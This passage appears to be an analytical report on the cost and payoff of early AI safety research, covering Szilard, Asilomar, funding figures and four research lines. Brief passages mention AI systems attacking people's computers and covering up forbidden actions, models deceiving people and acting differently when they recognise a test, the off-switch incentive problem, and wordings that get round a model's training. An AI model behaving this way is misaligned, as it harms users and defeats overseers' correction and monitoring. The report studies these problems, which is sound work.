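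If crowding is the cause, a small field loses its advantage as people join. Early researchers who recruited hundreds of others would be giving up some of that advantage.

### Five years without a result

Leo Szilard's search for a nuclear chain reaction shows what research can be like before a field has a method that works. In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart reconstructs the story from letters and interviews. In 1933 Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled from Germany to England, realised that if a neutron could make an atom release two more neutrons, the reaction might spread and release enormous energy. He spent the next five years looking for an element that would do this, and was the only person concentrating on the problem. Leading British physicists thought his idea unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind.

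Szilard had not yet tested uranium when scientists in Germany, Denmark and Sweden discovered in December 1938 that neutrons could split its nucleus. By the middle of March 1939, groups in Paris and New York had each shown that the splitting released more neutrons. By the spring of 1940, other physicists had worked out how to produce plutonium and how to make a bomb from a rare form of uranium. After five years of work that produced almost nothing, physicists had developed most of the basic ideas in about 16 months.

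A larger budget might not have helped. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, the nuclear weapons historian says that Szilard wanted to start with iridium, fifteen places from uranium in the periodic table. Enrico Fermi had already bombarded uranium with slowed neutrons by 1935 and found interesting radioactive products, but he and almost everyone else failed to recognise that the nucleus was splitting. Physicists had the equipment but lacked the idea that a nucleus could break in two.

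An estimate of the returns to nuclear chain-reaction research made in 1938 would have been close to zero. Rescher's and Bloom's curves don't start with a flat period like this, perhaps because nobody collects statistics on a field while only one person is working in it.

Wellerstein thinks Szilard's early work prepared him to see what fission meant and to tell quickly which of his old ideas were good. The benefit to physics was small, since the French team found the neutrons at about the same time without five years of preparation. Szilard's head start mattered more to his efforts to keep the discovery secret.

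### Trying to prevent a disaster in advance

Szilard worried about the dangers from the beginning. In 1935 he wrote that action would seem premature to many people until it was too late. His efforts are a rare test of early work on the risks of a technology that didn't yet exist. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* looked for past efforts that shared the features said to make AI safety unpromising, such as a new kind of danger, little concern among leading scientists and a start at least 15 years ahead. It judged Szilard's secret patent of 1934 a reasonably good match. The first atomic bomb came 11 years later, short of the 15, but he may well have expected it to take longer.

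Szilard's patent cost him very little, but it also achieved little. The British War Office turned it down, and the Admiralty agreed in 1936 to keep it secret. MIRI's *New report* (2015), a summary of Katja Grace's study of Szilard, concludes that the patent neither kept nuclear technology secret nor brought it to the military's attention.

Szilard's 1939 campaign to stop physicists from publishing did more. It took some letters and telegrams and delayed some papers, and most of the American, British and Danish scientists he approached agreed to it, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris did not. As Weart explains, Szilard had told the French in February that a telegram might follow, and when none came for weeks they assumed he had dropped the plan. When a telegram did arrive, they doubted that everyone would keep to an agreement that seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of the scientific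 community. They might have taken it more seriously from Fermi or Niels Bohr, who had the prestige that Szilard lacked and could not have bought with a research grant.

Joliot-Curie's paper led several countries to start nuclear weapons programmes. MIRI still thinks that Szilard's campaign probably slowed the German programme in expectation, though this may not have mattered because the Germans fell far behind for other reasons. Grace's interview suggests that the campaign had a more lasting effect by creating the first serious system for checking physics papers for security risks, which the wartime government later built on.

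The letter that Szilard and Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939 was also cheap, but it probably changed little. It led to a small committee, and Wellerstein thinks a similar one would have appeared anyway. A British report in 1941 prompted the push to build a bomb. When Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, asked for a full production programme in late 1942, he expected it to cost $400 million, a fifth of the $2 billion it eventually cost.

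Biologists had more success in getting their colleagues to cooperate in the 1970s, when they had learned to combine DNA from different organisms and feared that they might create new diseases, such as a gut bacterium that caused cancer. In July 1974, a committee called for a voluntary halt to some of these experiments (Grace, 2015, *The Asilomar Conference*), and everyone complied. The following February, some 150 people met at Asilomar in California to discuss how to continue safely (Cobb, 2025, *Money and murder*). The conference ended the halt and produced safety rules that the main American funder of medical research then made a condition of its grants.

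Scientists delayed three types of experiment by about seven months, held the conference and had to work within the rules. Laboratories became safer, which was useful because many newcomers to the field had never learned to handle microbes. Scientists also gained public trust and avoided stricter regulation. But the dangers they had feared turned out to be close to non-existent, so nobody knows whether the rules would have prevented a disaster. One of the main precautions was a strain of bacteria meant to be too weak to survive outside the laboratory, but it proved hardier than its makers believed.

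Grace also shows why partial progress on safety can be worth so little. Suppose that a dangerous organism escapes about once a month and that better procedures halve the rate. The procedures halve the harm if each escape causes a brief stomach ache, but if a single escape would destroy civilisation, they only delay that by about a month.

Asilomar is a poor example of early research, because the scientists were dealing with experiments they could already do. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, recalled that they spent little time on dangers more than five years away. Grace found no sign that anyone had foreseen the technology many years ahead or prepared for it. If anything, the case supports waiting, since scientists in a small field organised a response within months of seeing the danger. But the response relied heavily on familiar measures, such as sealed laboratories and careful handling.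 Researchers who have to invent their safety methods first may not be able to respond so fast.

Neither case shows early technical research making a dangerous technology safe. Grace asked Wellerstein for other examples of people who predicted a problem many years ahead and did something useful about it. He could recall only the predictions, made after the Second World War, of "push-button" war with nuclear rockets, which led to little besides more investment in the rockets.

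### How far the comparison holds

The curves from physics, mathematics and chips come from fields that succeeded. People who spent their careers on subjects that never produced a reliable method made few first-rate discoveries, so they seldom appear in such data. Leaving them out makes early research look more productive than it was. Someone who joined a new field in 1850 could not know whether it would turn out like thermodynamics or like phrenology, the study of character from the shape of the skull, so an estimate of the average return on early research has to include both kinds of field.

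Famous attempts at prevention are also a biased sample, although the direction of the bias is less clear. Historians remember Szilard because the bomb worked. If a precaution worked so well that nobody noticed the danger, it would be missing from Grace's cases.

Citation counts measure attention, and a control method can attract a lot of it before it fails on a more capable system. Medical trials eventually show whether a popular treatment works, but a method for controlling future AI may have no comparable test for years. A rapid rise in influential papers would therefore be weak evidence that the field was solving its problem.

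Researchers in the older sciences also had more freedom to choose their problems. A count of first-rate discoveries includes whatever physicists happened to find, and a count of approved drugs includes any drug that works. When a problem proved too hard, researchers could move to an easier one without lowering the total. Control researchers can also do this for a while, which may well make their early results easier to get. But a safe system may depend on solving a few particular problems, and easy results elsewhere will not make up for failing to solve them. Szilard, for example, needed one specific fact about uranium, and other discoveries in nuclear physics could not have replaced it.

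A deadline makes this harder. A control method that arrives after the system it was meant for may be worthless, whereas a theorem is just as useful to the total if it is proved ten years late. No budget could have guaranteed the discovery of fission by 1936, but by late 1942 the American government knew what it had to build and could finish sooner by hiring more people and building more factories. The first bomb was ready about six months after the date Bush had forecast.

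## What the research costs in people, money and computing

Charitable funders will probably give about $1.85 billion to AI safety in 2026, which casts doubt on the premise that hardly anyone is researching how to control advanced AI. But some of that money pays for policy work and advocacy, and funding is now easier to find than people who can use it well.

### Counting researchers and money

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists thirteen funders that together expect to give $1.85 billion. Manifund runs a website where donors pay for publicly posted projects. Many of the bulletin's figures are best guesses, and the total counts some money twice because funders also give through one another. The second-largest entry, $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, is an estimate, and by November the foundation had not published a list of its AI safety grants. The total excludes government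 funding and AI companies' spending on their own safety teams.

Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of this funding. It committed $168 million to technical safety, security and training in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Some of these grants run for several years, so spending will lag behind commitments.

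People are harder to count. The most detailed public tally, from September 2025, lists the equivalent of 620 full-time technical researchers at 68 organisations. It relies on web searches to find the organisations and on their websites to estimate staff numbers. The total includes 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta, but an outsider can only guess at the figures for these companies. The tally misses many Chinese groups and university researchers who don't call their work AI safety.

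It also lists 50 people at the UK's AI Security Institute, whereas the institute's *The Alignment Project* mentions more than 100 technical staff, some of whom may work on other things. It overcounts elsewhere by listing one organisation twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. The true figure is probably well above 620.

The founding dates in the tally allow a rough estimate of the number of researchers in earlier years. If every organisation had always been its present size, there would have been 56 technical researchers in 2015 and 154 in 2020. Both numbers are probably too high, since most organisations start small. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* cites a Centre for Effective Altruism estimate of about $9 million for the whole field in 2017.

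| Year | Technical researchers | Funding | What the funding figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 56 | About $2 million a year, plus $10 million from Elon Musk | MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute and Musk's one-off gift |
| 2017 | 110 | About $9 million | All AI safety spending |
| 2020 | 154 | — | — |
| 2025 | 620 | About $566 million | Manifund's list, including policy work |
| 2026 | No full count yet | About $1.85 billion expected | The same list, with several new funders |

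Between 2017 and 2025, funding grew about sixtyfold, while the number of technical researchers grew about sixfold. Part of the gap is spending on policy and advocacy, which employed nearly 500 more people by 2025. Another part is money that organisations have been promised but haven't yet spent. The rest suggests that a year of research has become much more expensive.

### What one project costs

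Anthropic's fellowship pays engineers and researchers to spend four months on a safety project. Under its published terms for 2026, a fellow receives $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month for computing. Over four months, that comes to about $67,000 for the fellow and $60,000 for computing, or $127,000 in total, before the cost of the office and the mentor's time. A full year at the same rate would cost about $380,000.

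More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and Anthropic reports that over 65% of them have published work from the fellowship. At the 2026 rates, the direct cost is at most about $195,000 for each fellow who publishes, including the money spent on those who don't. That is cheap compared with most laboratory science, but the figure doesn't measure how much a typical paper helps.

For summer 2026, MATS, a training programme for new safety researchers in Berkeley and London, offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend and a $12,000 computing budget for twelve weeks. In its plans for the year, MATS estimated that each extra fellow would cost about $40,800 in total, including housing, meals and staff. It raised the computing budget to $8,000 a month in the autumn, and for January 2027 it is offering up to $16,000 a month on its technical tracks. Twelve weeks at that maximum would cost about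 $44,000, nearly four times the summer computing budget and nearly three times the summer stipend.

It is hard to tell how much of this increase the research requires. Coefficient Giving often encourages the groups it supports to plan for more computing and higher salaries. A researcher with $16,000 a month will spend it, but might have done nearly as well with half. Published budgets therefore show what funders are willing to pay, which may be much more than the minimum needed to get a result.

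Grants for whole projects vary even more. The UK's Alignment Project, which the AI Security Institute runs with companies, charities and other governments, gave its first grantees between £50,000 and £1 million each. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the total at £27 million, an average of £450,000 per project. The table compares these grants with other awards, mostly from Manifund's list.

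| Award | Size |
|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact, mostly quick grants to individuals | $7,200 on average |
| Corrigibility Research Fund, first round | $16,500 on average |
| grantmaking.ai, a single round in 2026 | $30,300 on average |
| MATS, stipend and computing for twelve weeks in 2027 | Up to $62,000 |
| Anthropic fellowship, four months | About $127,000 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, main round of 2026 | $549,000 on average |
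| UK Alignment Project | £450,000 on average |
| AI Forge, a US government programme for universities | About $1.5 million for a year |
| Coefficient Giving's grant to Redwood Research | Over $35 million a year for two years |

The Redwood grant would fund about 90 people for a year at the rate Anthropic pays its fellows, while the smallest awards cover a few weeks of one person's time or a plane ticket. Whether control research is cheap or expensive therefore depends on which of these awards is meant.

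### Who can do which kind of work

Theoretical research is still cheap because it needs little besides salaries. The Corrigibility Research Fund pays for work on AI systems that let people correct them or shut them down, and its first round cost $132,000 for eight recipients. The Alignment Project has also backed theorists. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, for example, are applying the economics of rules and incentives to the control of AI, a project that requires economists more than computing.

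Experiments on models that anyone can download, or use over the internet for a fee, cost more, but outsiders can still run them. Even Anthropic's fellows work mainly with such models, so a university group with the same allowance could attempt much of what they do. Small grants can cover the costs. In March 2025 Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million on technical safety projects over five months. Its call for proposals, which Narayanan (2025) forwarded to a university mailing list, invited requests for anything from model fees to the launch of a new organisation.

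Research costs more when it involves training large models. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, also grantees of the Alignment Project, are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict, and they have to try it on fairly large models to learn whether it works. The UK government announced up to £5 million in computing credits from Amazon for work like this, to allow experiments "beyond typical academic reach". NVIDIA has since promised computing worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

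Researchers who need to see inside a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence, need access from its developer, however much computing power they have. A paying customer can send the model text and read its replies, but usually can't examine its internal workings or repeat its training with one step changed. The developer's staff and any outsiders it admits can do both. Access is valuable enough that the AI Security Institute advertises "priority access to top models" to people it hopes to hire. Anthropic tells applicants that it expects the most valuable AI research to be "big science", done by one large team on a few projects.

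Outside groups can now afford big projects. In 2015 none of them could have paid for $100 million of experiments on a control problem. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Another nonprofit laboratory, FAR.AI, raised three times Musk's 2015 gift in a single year, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Such funding does not give outside groups the right to examine the inner workings of models that companies keep from competitors, so permission limits that kind of research more than money does.

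### What holds the field back

In 2015 applicants asked for ten times the money available, but the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, now has too few grantmakers to direct the money available. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a spring 2026 recruitment appeal for its AI teams, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to spend tens of billions of dollars over several years and a tiny number of people able to advise them. A new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. If Coefficient Giving hires one person fewer, that money usually goes unspent for another year. Coefficient Giving had just extended the application deadline because too few people had applied.

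A commenter who had sometimes worked as a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund found this hard to believe. The fund takes on people for a month or two to direct millions of dollars to organisations that seem good and short of money. The commenter could name five groups able to use another $10 million, and argued that Coefficient Giving could do this kind of grantmaking too if it works, and that the Survival and Flourishing Fund should stop if it doesn't.

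The reply was that a good organisation can have a funding gap because it wants money from someone else, is waiting for staff to review its next grant, or has extra projects that may fall below Coefficient Giving's standard. Much of the new staff's time would go into working out which organisations are missing and finding people to found them, which takes far longer than answering applications. This explains the shortage reasonably well, but it also means that the shortage depends partly on how selective the funder is, since Coefficient Giving could give out money faster if it accepted weaker projects.

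Small applicants still go without funding because money is short. The grantmaking.ai round had $1 million for 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91 projects, and the money funded 33. If all the winners were among the endorsed projects, 58 endorsed projects got nothing. Funding them at the average award would have cost less than $1.8 million, a tiny fraction of the billion dollars Coefficient Giving expects to commit. The Alignment Project turned away more applicants, making 60 awards from over 800 applications, although only 101 applicants reached the full proposal stage.

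The shortage of experienced people is harder to fix. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people should finish research fellowships in AI safety in 2026, three or four times the number of technical researchers in the 2025 tally. Most of these fellows are junior and need supervision. Senior researchers have little time to provide it, so organisations hire the few newcomers who can already work alone. Grantmakers are also short of experienced people. Coefficient Giving has done well with recruits straight from university, but it can take only a limited number without more experienced managers.

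A large donation does little in the short run to ease the shortage of good supervisors, because they take years to develop. The people who could train newcomers are also in demand to do research, judge grants and found organisations. MATS draws its mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Redwood, and teaching takes time away from their own projects. Ord's 2014 advice to put recruiting and training before most specific research therefore looks sound.

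Experienced people are therefore probably the main limit on the field as a whole. In Cook and Corlouer's spending model, with their exponent of 0.3, raising a year's spending from $566 million to $1.85 billion would yield only about 43% more research. The exponent was a guess, but a shortage of supervisors should produce similarly diminishing returns.

### How much of the neglect is left

Control research remains tiny compared with the industry it is meant to make safe. In October 2026, Fortune reported that Amazon planned about $220 billion in capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The total is as much as $740 billion, or about $400 for every dollar on Manifund's list. This ratio is rough because some of the spending has nothing to do with AI and the list omits the companies' own safety work.

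Whether the next result will be cheap depends on how much funding control research itself has already received. Coefficient Giving's technical commitments since the start of 2024 should exceed $1.5 billion by the end of this year. If the field had spent $30 million in total up to 2015, a generous estimate, then the total has grown at least fiftyfold, counting commitments as already spent. Under logarithmic returns, an extra million dollars now buys about a fiftieth of what it bought then. If returns diminish more slowly, as on the curve Open Philanthropy used for GiveWell's grants, it buys a little under a quarter.

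Both figures vary by topic. In the 2025 tally, organisations devoted to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, had 122 people, those that mainly test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour had 100, and those devoted to AI control in the narrow sense had 11. The tally gives each organisation only one label, so the 11 excludes anyone working on control at the AI Security Institute or inside a company. Redwood, which had 10 of the 11, now has money to grow.

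Eight people worked on the mathematical theory of ideal reasoners, which was MIRI's subject. Critch thought it among the most neglected subjects in 2015, and it has become more neglected since, because by 2024 MIRI had closed its research team and turned to advocacy. Almost nobody does this work now, and a year of it costs little more than a salary. But the people who knew the subject best chose to leave it, and a newcomer would do well to find out why before assuming that a field with so few people is a good opportunity. By contrast, hundreds of people now run experiments on current models, and the shortage is of people with the experience to judge which experiments are worth doing.

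## Four early lines of research and what they delivered

Four lines of control research are old enough to have a record of costs and results: learning from human feedback, the mathematical theory of ideal reasoners, defences against misleading inputs, and interpretability. All four produced results quickly and for little money, but only learning from human feedback soon became a standard part of building AI.

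### Learning from human feedback

In his early essays, Christiano described a user who presses a button to reward a machine. In practice, a learning machine may need thousands of hours of experience, and nobody wants to press a button for that long. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) got round this by training a second network, a reward model, to predict what the person would say.

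The person watches two clips of the machine's attempts, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. The reward model scores every moment of a clip, and R is the clip's total score. It assumes that:

chance that the person prefers clip 1 = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

If clip 1 scores one point more than clip 2, the person should choose it about 73% of the time, rising to about 95% if it scores three points more. A program adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the person's choices. The machine practises for as long as necessary using the predicted scores, while the person keeps comparing new clips.

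With 700 comparisons, simulated robots learned eight standard tasks nearly as well as robots that could see the true score. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a task nobody had a scoring formula for, from 900 comparisons made in under an hour. Results on Atari video games were mixed, with about 5,500 comparisons. The system never got past the first level of Q*bert, but it beat an ordinary training method at a racing game because people gave it credit for any progress towards overtaking.

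One Atari run used about $25 of computing and five hours of labour, worth $36 at the US minimum wage. The researchers' time must have cost far more. If all six authors had worked on the project for a full year, at the $380,000 a year implied by Anthropic's current fellowship terms, their time would have cost about $2.3 million. That estimate is probably too high, but even that amount is cheap for a method the whole industry later adopted.

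Christiano and colleagues already saw diminishing returns from reducing human labour. The reward model had cut human time by a factor of roughly a thousand, so the same run without it would have needed about $36,000 of labour. Eliminating the remaining labour would have saved only $36 of the run's $61 cost.

The larger gain came from applying the method to GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained to predict the next word of a text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) did this in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, after some trials on writing style and summaries. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the model's attempts. OpenAI called the resulting models InstructGPT.

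Training GPT-3 had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days, each equal to a day's work for a machine that does a million billion calculations a second. Training the largest InstructGPT model on the sample answers took another 4.9 petaflop/s-days and training it on feedback took 60, which together come to less than 2% of the original amount. The contractors preferred its answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size. On tasks where the answer should have used only the information supplied, the share of answers with made-up facts fell from 41% with GPT-3 to 21% with InstructGPT.

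These figures leave out the largest cost, which was building GPT-3. OpenAI had already done that for other reasons. Christiano had worried that users would choose an unsafe system because it was cheaper, but in this case people preferred the better-behaved model.

That commercial appeal is also a reason to think much of this would have happened without safety researchers. Other groups had already used human ratings to improve translation and dialogue systems, and companies commonly trained models on human data for their own products. By 2021 two rival methods, FLAN and T0, were using existing public datasets to teach models to follow instructions. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) treats InstructGPT simply as a cheap way to improve a model's abilities. On a few tests it matched the gain expected from increasing training computation more than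 130-fold, but on many standard language tests it brought little or no improvement.

The rival methods did worse on customers' requests. Ouyang and colleagues compared each method with a GPT-3 that had learned only from the sample answers. InstructGPT won 73% of its comparisons, while their versions of FLAN and T0 won 30% and 27%. OpenAI's alignment team therefore seems to have found a better method sooner, perhaps by a year or two, though nobody can measure the gap. In Cotton-Barratt's models, that head start is most of the benefit. Some of the benefit was commercial, because a model that follows instructions is easier to sell and the income helps pay for a more powerful one.

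The method also has a basic weakness, because it trains a model to produce what its judges approve of. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and usually only one of them judged each comparison, to save money. InstructGPT usually followed instructions, even harmful ones. When asked to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 did. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their work on existing models did not directly address the problems that arise only with superhuman ones.

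A reward model can also be wrong about what its judges want, as a harmless failure in the 2017 experiments showed. In some tests, a program that knew the true score made the comparisons instead of people. When it made them only at the start of training, the system playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. Collecting comparisons throughout training fixed this, but with human judges that works only as long as they understand what they are looking at. Companies still use human feedback, along with judgements by other AI systems, but this has not been enough. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, mentions attacks by Claude and other AI systems on real people's computers, as well as attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

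### Agent foundations

Agent foundations is MIRI's name for the mathematics of an ideal reasoner that is part of the world it reasons about. The usual theory of rational choice describes a decision-maker that stands outside the world, sees every logical consequence of its beliefs and cannot be rewritten. No real AI system fits this description. MIRI hoped a better theory would let engineers know what they were aiming at before they built anything powerful.

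One early problem was how to design an AI system that lets people switch it off. Suppose a system earns points for finishing a task and a different number for being shut down. If finishing is worth more, the system has a reason to stop people from pressing the off switch, and if shutdown is worth more, it has a reason to press the switch itself. Making the two equal removes both incentives, but then the system has no reason to keep the switch working or to include one in any new system it builds. Nate Soares and three colleagues described this problem in 2015 and found no satisfactory solution, but they gave the field a clear problem and a name for it, corrigibility. Funders were still paying people to work on it in 2026.

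The best-known positive result came in 2016, when a group that included Critch found a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. The method, called logical induction, treats each probability as the price of a bet that pays $1 if the statement is true. It sets the prices so that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. In principle a computer could run the method, but the method is far too slow to use.

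These results cost very little. Running all of MIRI for two years at its 2014 income would have cost $2.4 million, about the same as the high estimate for the 2017 experiments on human feedback. MIRI grew a good deal afterwards, and by 2020 it had probably spent a few tens of millions of dollars in total.

In 2017 MIRI started a second research programme, most of which it kept private. MIRI's 2024 strategy update quotes Soares's December 2020 statement that this programme had "largely failed", meaning that he and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. Soares was writing about the newer programme, though people sometimes take his statement as a verdict on agent foundations. MIRI kept supporting both programmes on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022 while it looked for better plans.

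MIRI (2024) later concluded that alignment research across the whole field had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster", and moved its main effort to informing policymakers and the public. It still had reserves for about two years when it made this change. In its newsletter that April, MIRI explained that it had become less hopeful about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about an international agreement to stop frontier development for a very long time.

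The best defence of agent foundations is that the work requires many steps that must be done in order. If a usable theory takes fifteen such steps, the work will look useless to anyone who checks after the third. An early critic of probability theory could have called it useless for the same reason. On this view, MIRI may have been making reasonable progress on a job that was too long, which would explain why it now asks for more time rather than more researchers.

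This defence may be right, but it is hard to test. One sign of a long theory in progress is that later results build on earlier ones. Some of MIRI's own later work does build on logical induction. Outside MIRI's circle the evidence is weak, and Ouyang and colleagues cited theoretical results from 2015 mainly as an example of how abstract alignment research had been. The defence also undercuts part of the claim that early research is cheap. If the first three steps are worth nothing until someone takes the other twelve, the relevant cost is that of all fifteen, which is unknown.

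### Adversarial examples

In 2013 researchers found that they could make an image classifier mistake a school bus for an ostrich by altering the picture too slightly for a person to notice. Such altered inputs are called adversarial examples. The problem suited a small budget, because anyone with a graphics card and a public collection of pictures could invent a defence and test it in a few weeks. Within about ten years researchers had written thousands of papers on adversarial examples.

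In the standard version of the problem, an attacker can change every pixel in a picture by a small amount, often about 3% of the range from dark to bright. Researchers then measure the share of test pictures that the classifier still labels correctly under the strongest attack they know. On a popular set of small colour pictures, an ordinary network labels about 95% correctly without an attack and almost none with one.

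The first defence that held up was to attack the network during training and teach it the right answers. By 2017, networks trained this way were right a little under half the time when attacked. Thousands of papers later, in the mid-2020s, the best networks were right a little over 70% of the time. The error rate had fallen from about 55% to just under 30%, so it had not quite halved in about seven years. The later gains also took more resources, since they relied heavily on larger networks and enormous numbers of artificial training pictures.

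Most of the other defences failed under their first serious attack. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences from papers that a leading conference had just accepted. They defeated six completely and one partly. The inventors had usually tested their defences against existing attacks, whereas a real attacker would study the defence and design a new attack against it.

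The number of papers is therefore a poor measure of how much work progress takes. If two of nine defences survive, each surviving defence took an average of four and a half papers, and it lasts only until someone finds a better attack. The goal was also narrower than the real problem, because someone who wants to fool a classifier can ignore the 3% limit and rotate the picture or put a sticker on the bus.

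Researchers did learn from the work to let a hostile team study a defence before trusting it, which is now usual in AI control in the narrow sense. The original problem is still unsolved, and a similar one has appeared in language models, where users find wordings that get round a model's training.

### Interpretability

Researchers can read every number inside a neural network, but for a long time they could learn very little from those numbers about why it gave a particular answer. Interpretability, the field that studies this question, looked like an excellent one for newcomers. At the end of 2022 Neel Nanda, who later led Google DeepMind's interpretability team, published a list of 200 open problems and encouraged people to try them because the field was young and had plenty of easy ones.

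One obstacle was that individual neurons, the small units that make up a network, often seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image network, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons to give each concept its own packs several into each neuron. In 2023 many researchers adopted a tool called a sparse autoencoder to separate these concepts. It is a second network that rewrites the activity of the first as a combination of a few items from a very long list, and researchers hoped that each item would stand for a single concept.

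Papers came quickly, partly because autoencoders were easy to score. An autoencoder scored better if it reproduced the original activity more accurately or with fewer items. It was less clear how much a good score mattered. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated how much a language model's predictions worsened when its activity at one layer was replaced with the best autoencoders' version. The predictions usually became as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

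Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on these autoencoders. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, reports that the team learned little in the first six months about whether they would work, and much more by trying to use them. For example, the researchers had predicted that a classifier built from an autoencoder's items would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Autoencoders were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a goal that other researchers had hidden in a model. But when Anthropic wanted to stop a model from behaving differently because it recognised a test, a simple adjustment computed from one pair of prompts worked better.

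The Google DeepMind team gave up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. It now starts from a practical problem, finds a task on current models that measures progress, and tries the simplest methods first. It aims to limit open-ended exploration to about two weeks. Part of its reasoning agrees with Hanson's view. Models now deceive people and recognise tests, so researchers have real behaviour to study. Where current models are very poor stand-ins for future ones, the team thinks it is usually best to wait.

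Readers disagreed about this. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, who had deliberately left interpretability off a list of open safety problems in 2021, called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". Another thought the team had drawn the wrong lesson, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world, and that a rule requiring work to pay off within ten years would have excluded them. This commenter also thought MIRI and Christiano had at least known what real progress would feel like. A third replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small practical steps. All three can cite history in support, but the kind of research the second commenter favours now faces a deadline that Newton's did not.

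*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* lists several useful results from the field, including a record-setting image classifier in 2013 and better designs for language models. But these mostly made AI more capable, which companies would pay for anyway.

Cammarata offers a more surprising defence in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that the main obstacle was partly imaginary and that superposition was the wrong explanation for the messy neurons. He works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and in 2019 he helped find the example that first persuaded people of superposition. He now thinks he misread it, and he knows of no second published example. In the image network where the problem was first seen, ordinary improvements to the design raised the share of easily understood neurons in the last layer from almost none to at least 99%.

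A project on language models that he started at OpenAI in 2023 could explain about 1.7% of neurons. From a preliminary check of a much newer model with better tools, he estimates that roughly 90% have one main function and only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from November, also finds that neurons are predictable and that a short description is enough for each one.

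Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and his percentages depend on what counts as one job. Even someone who knows what each neuron does may be unable to predict what billions of them will do together. But if Cammarata is largely right, much of the field spent about two years perfecting a tool for separating jobs that mostly weren't mixed together. A careful second look at one circuit in 2019 would have been a good example of what Ord calls course setting, and might have been more useful than a hundred cheap papers on autoencoders.

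Commercial interest in interpretability has grown. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about buying the company or working with it.

Anthropic's team has changed its priorities much as Google DeepMind's did. On 3 December 2026 Lindsey wrote that the team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks completely, but now prioritizes research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who only read a model's text may miss a problem. Another is that investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it misbehaved.

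Researchers have struggled to explain models completely, but they are having more success translating internal activity into ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one tool for this, which Anthropic used to check Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Anthropic now uses tools of this kind as the basis for monitors on its products, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

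This research as a whole is no longer cheap. At the fellowship rate, the 122 people the 2025 tally lists at interpretability organisations would cost about $46 million a year. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on pragmatic interpretability. Individual improvements can still be cheap. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described in *Circuits Updates* a fellowship project that improved a tool Anthropic had introduced earlier in the year for reading a model's intermediate thoughts. Returns on autoencoders fell quickly, but each new tool seems to allow more easy improvements.

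### Comparing the four

| Line of research | How researchers judged their success | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | True scores in games and simulations, then people's preferences on customers' requests | Standard practice, weak where people can't judge the work |
| Agent foundations | Whether a proof was correct and seemed relevant | About eight researchers |
| Adversarial examples | Score under attack, often with weak attacks | Unsolved |
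| Interpretability | Accuracy of the reconstruction, later success on practical tasks | Useful in audits and monitoring, no complete explanation |

The first results took few resources in all four cases, so early expense was a poor guide to what followed. It was more useful to know whether researchers had a test that they could not easily fool. In the 2017 robot work, the learning system never saw the true score, so the researchers could use that score to check whether the system had learned the right thing. People who invented defences against adversarial examples chose which attacks to test them against, and people who built autoencoders could improve their scores for months without learning whether the tool was useful. MIRI could check its proofs but not whether they were about the right problem.

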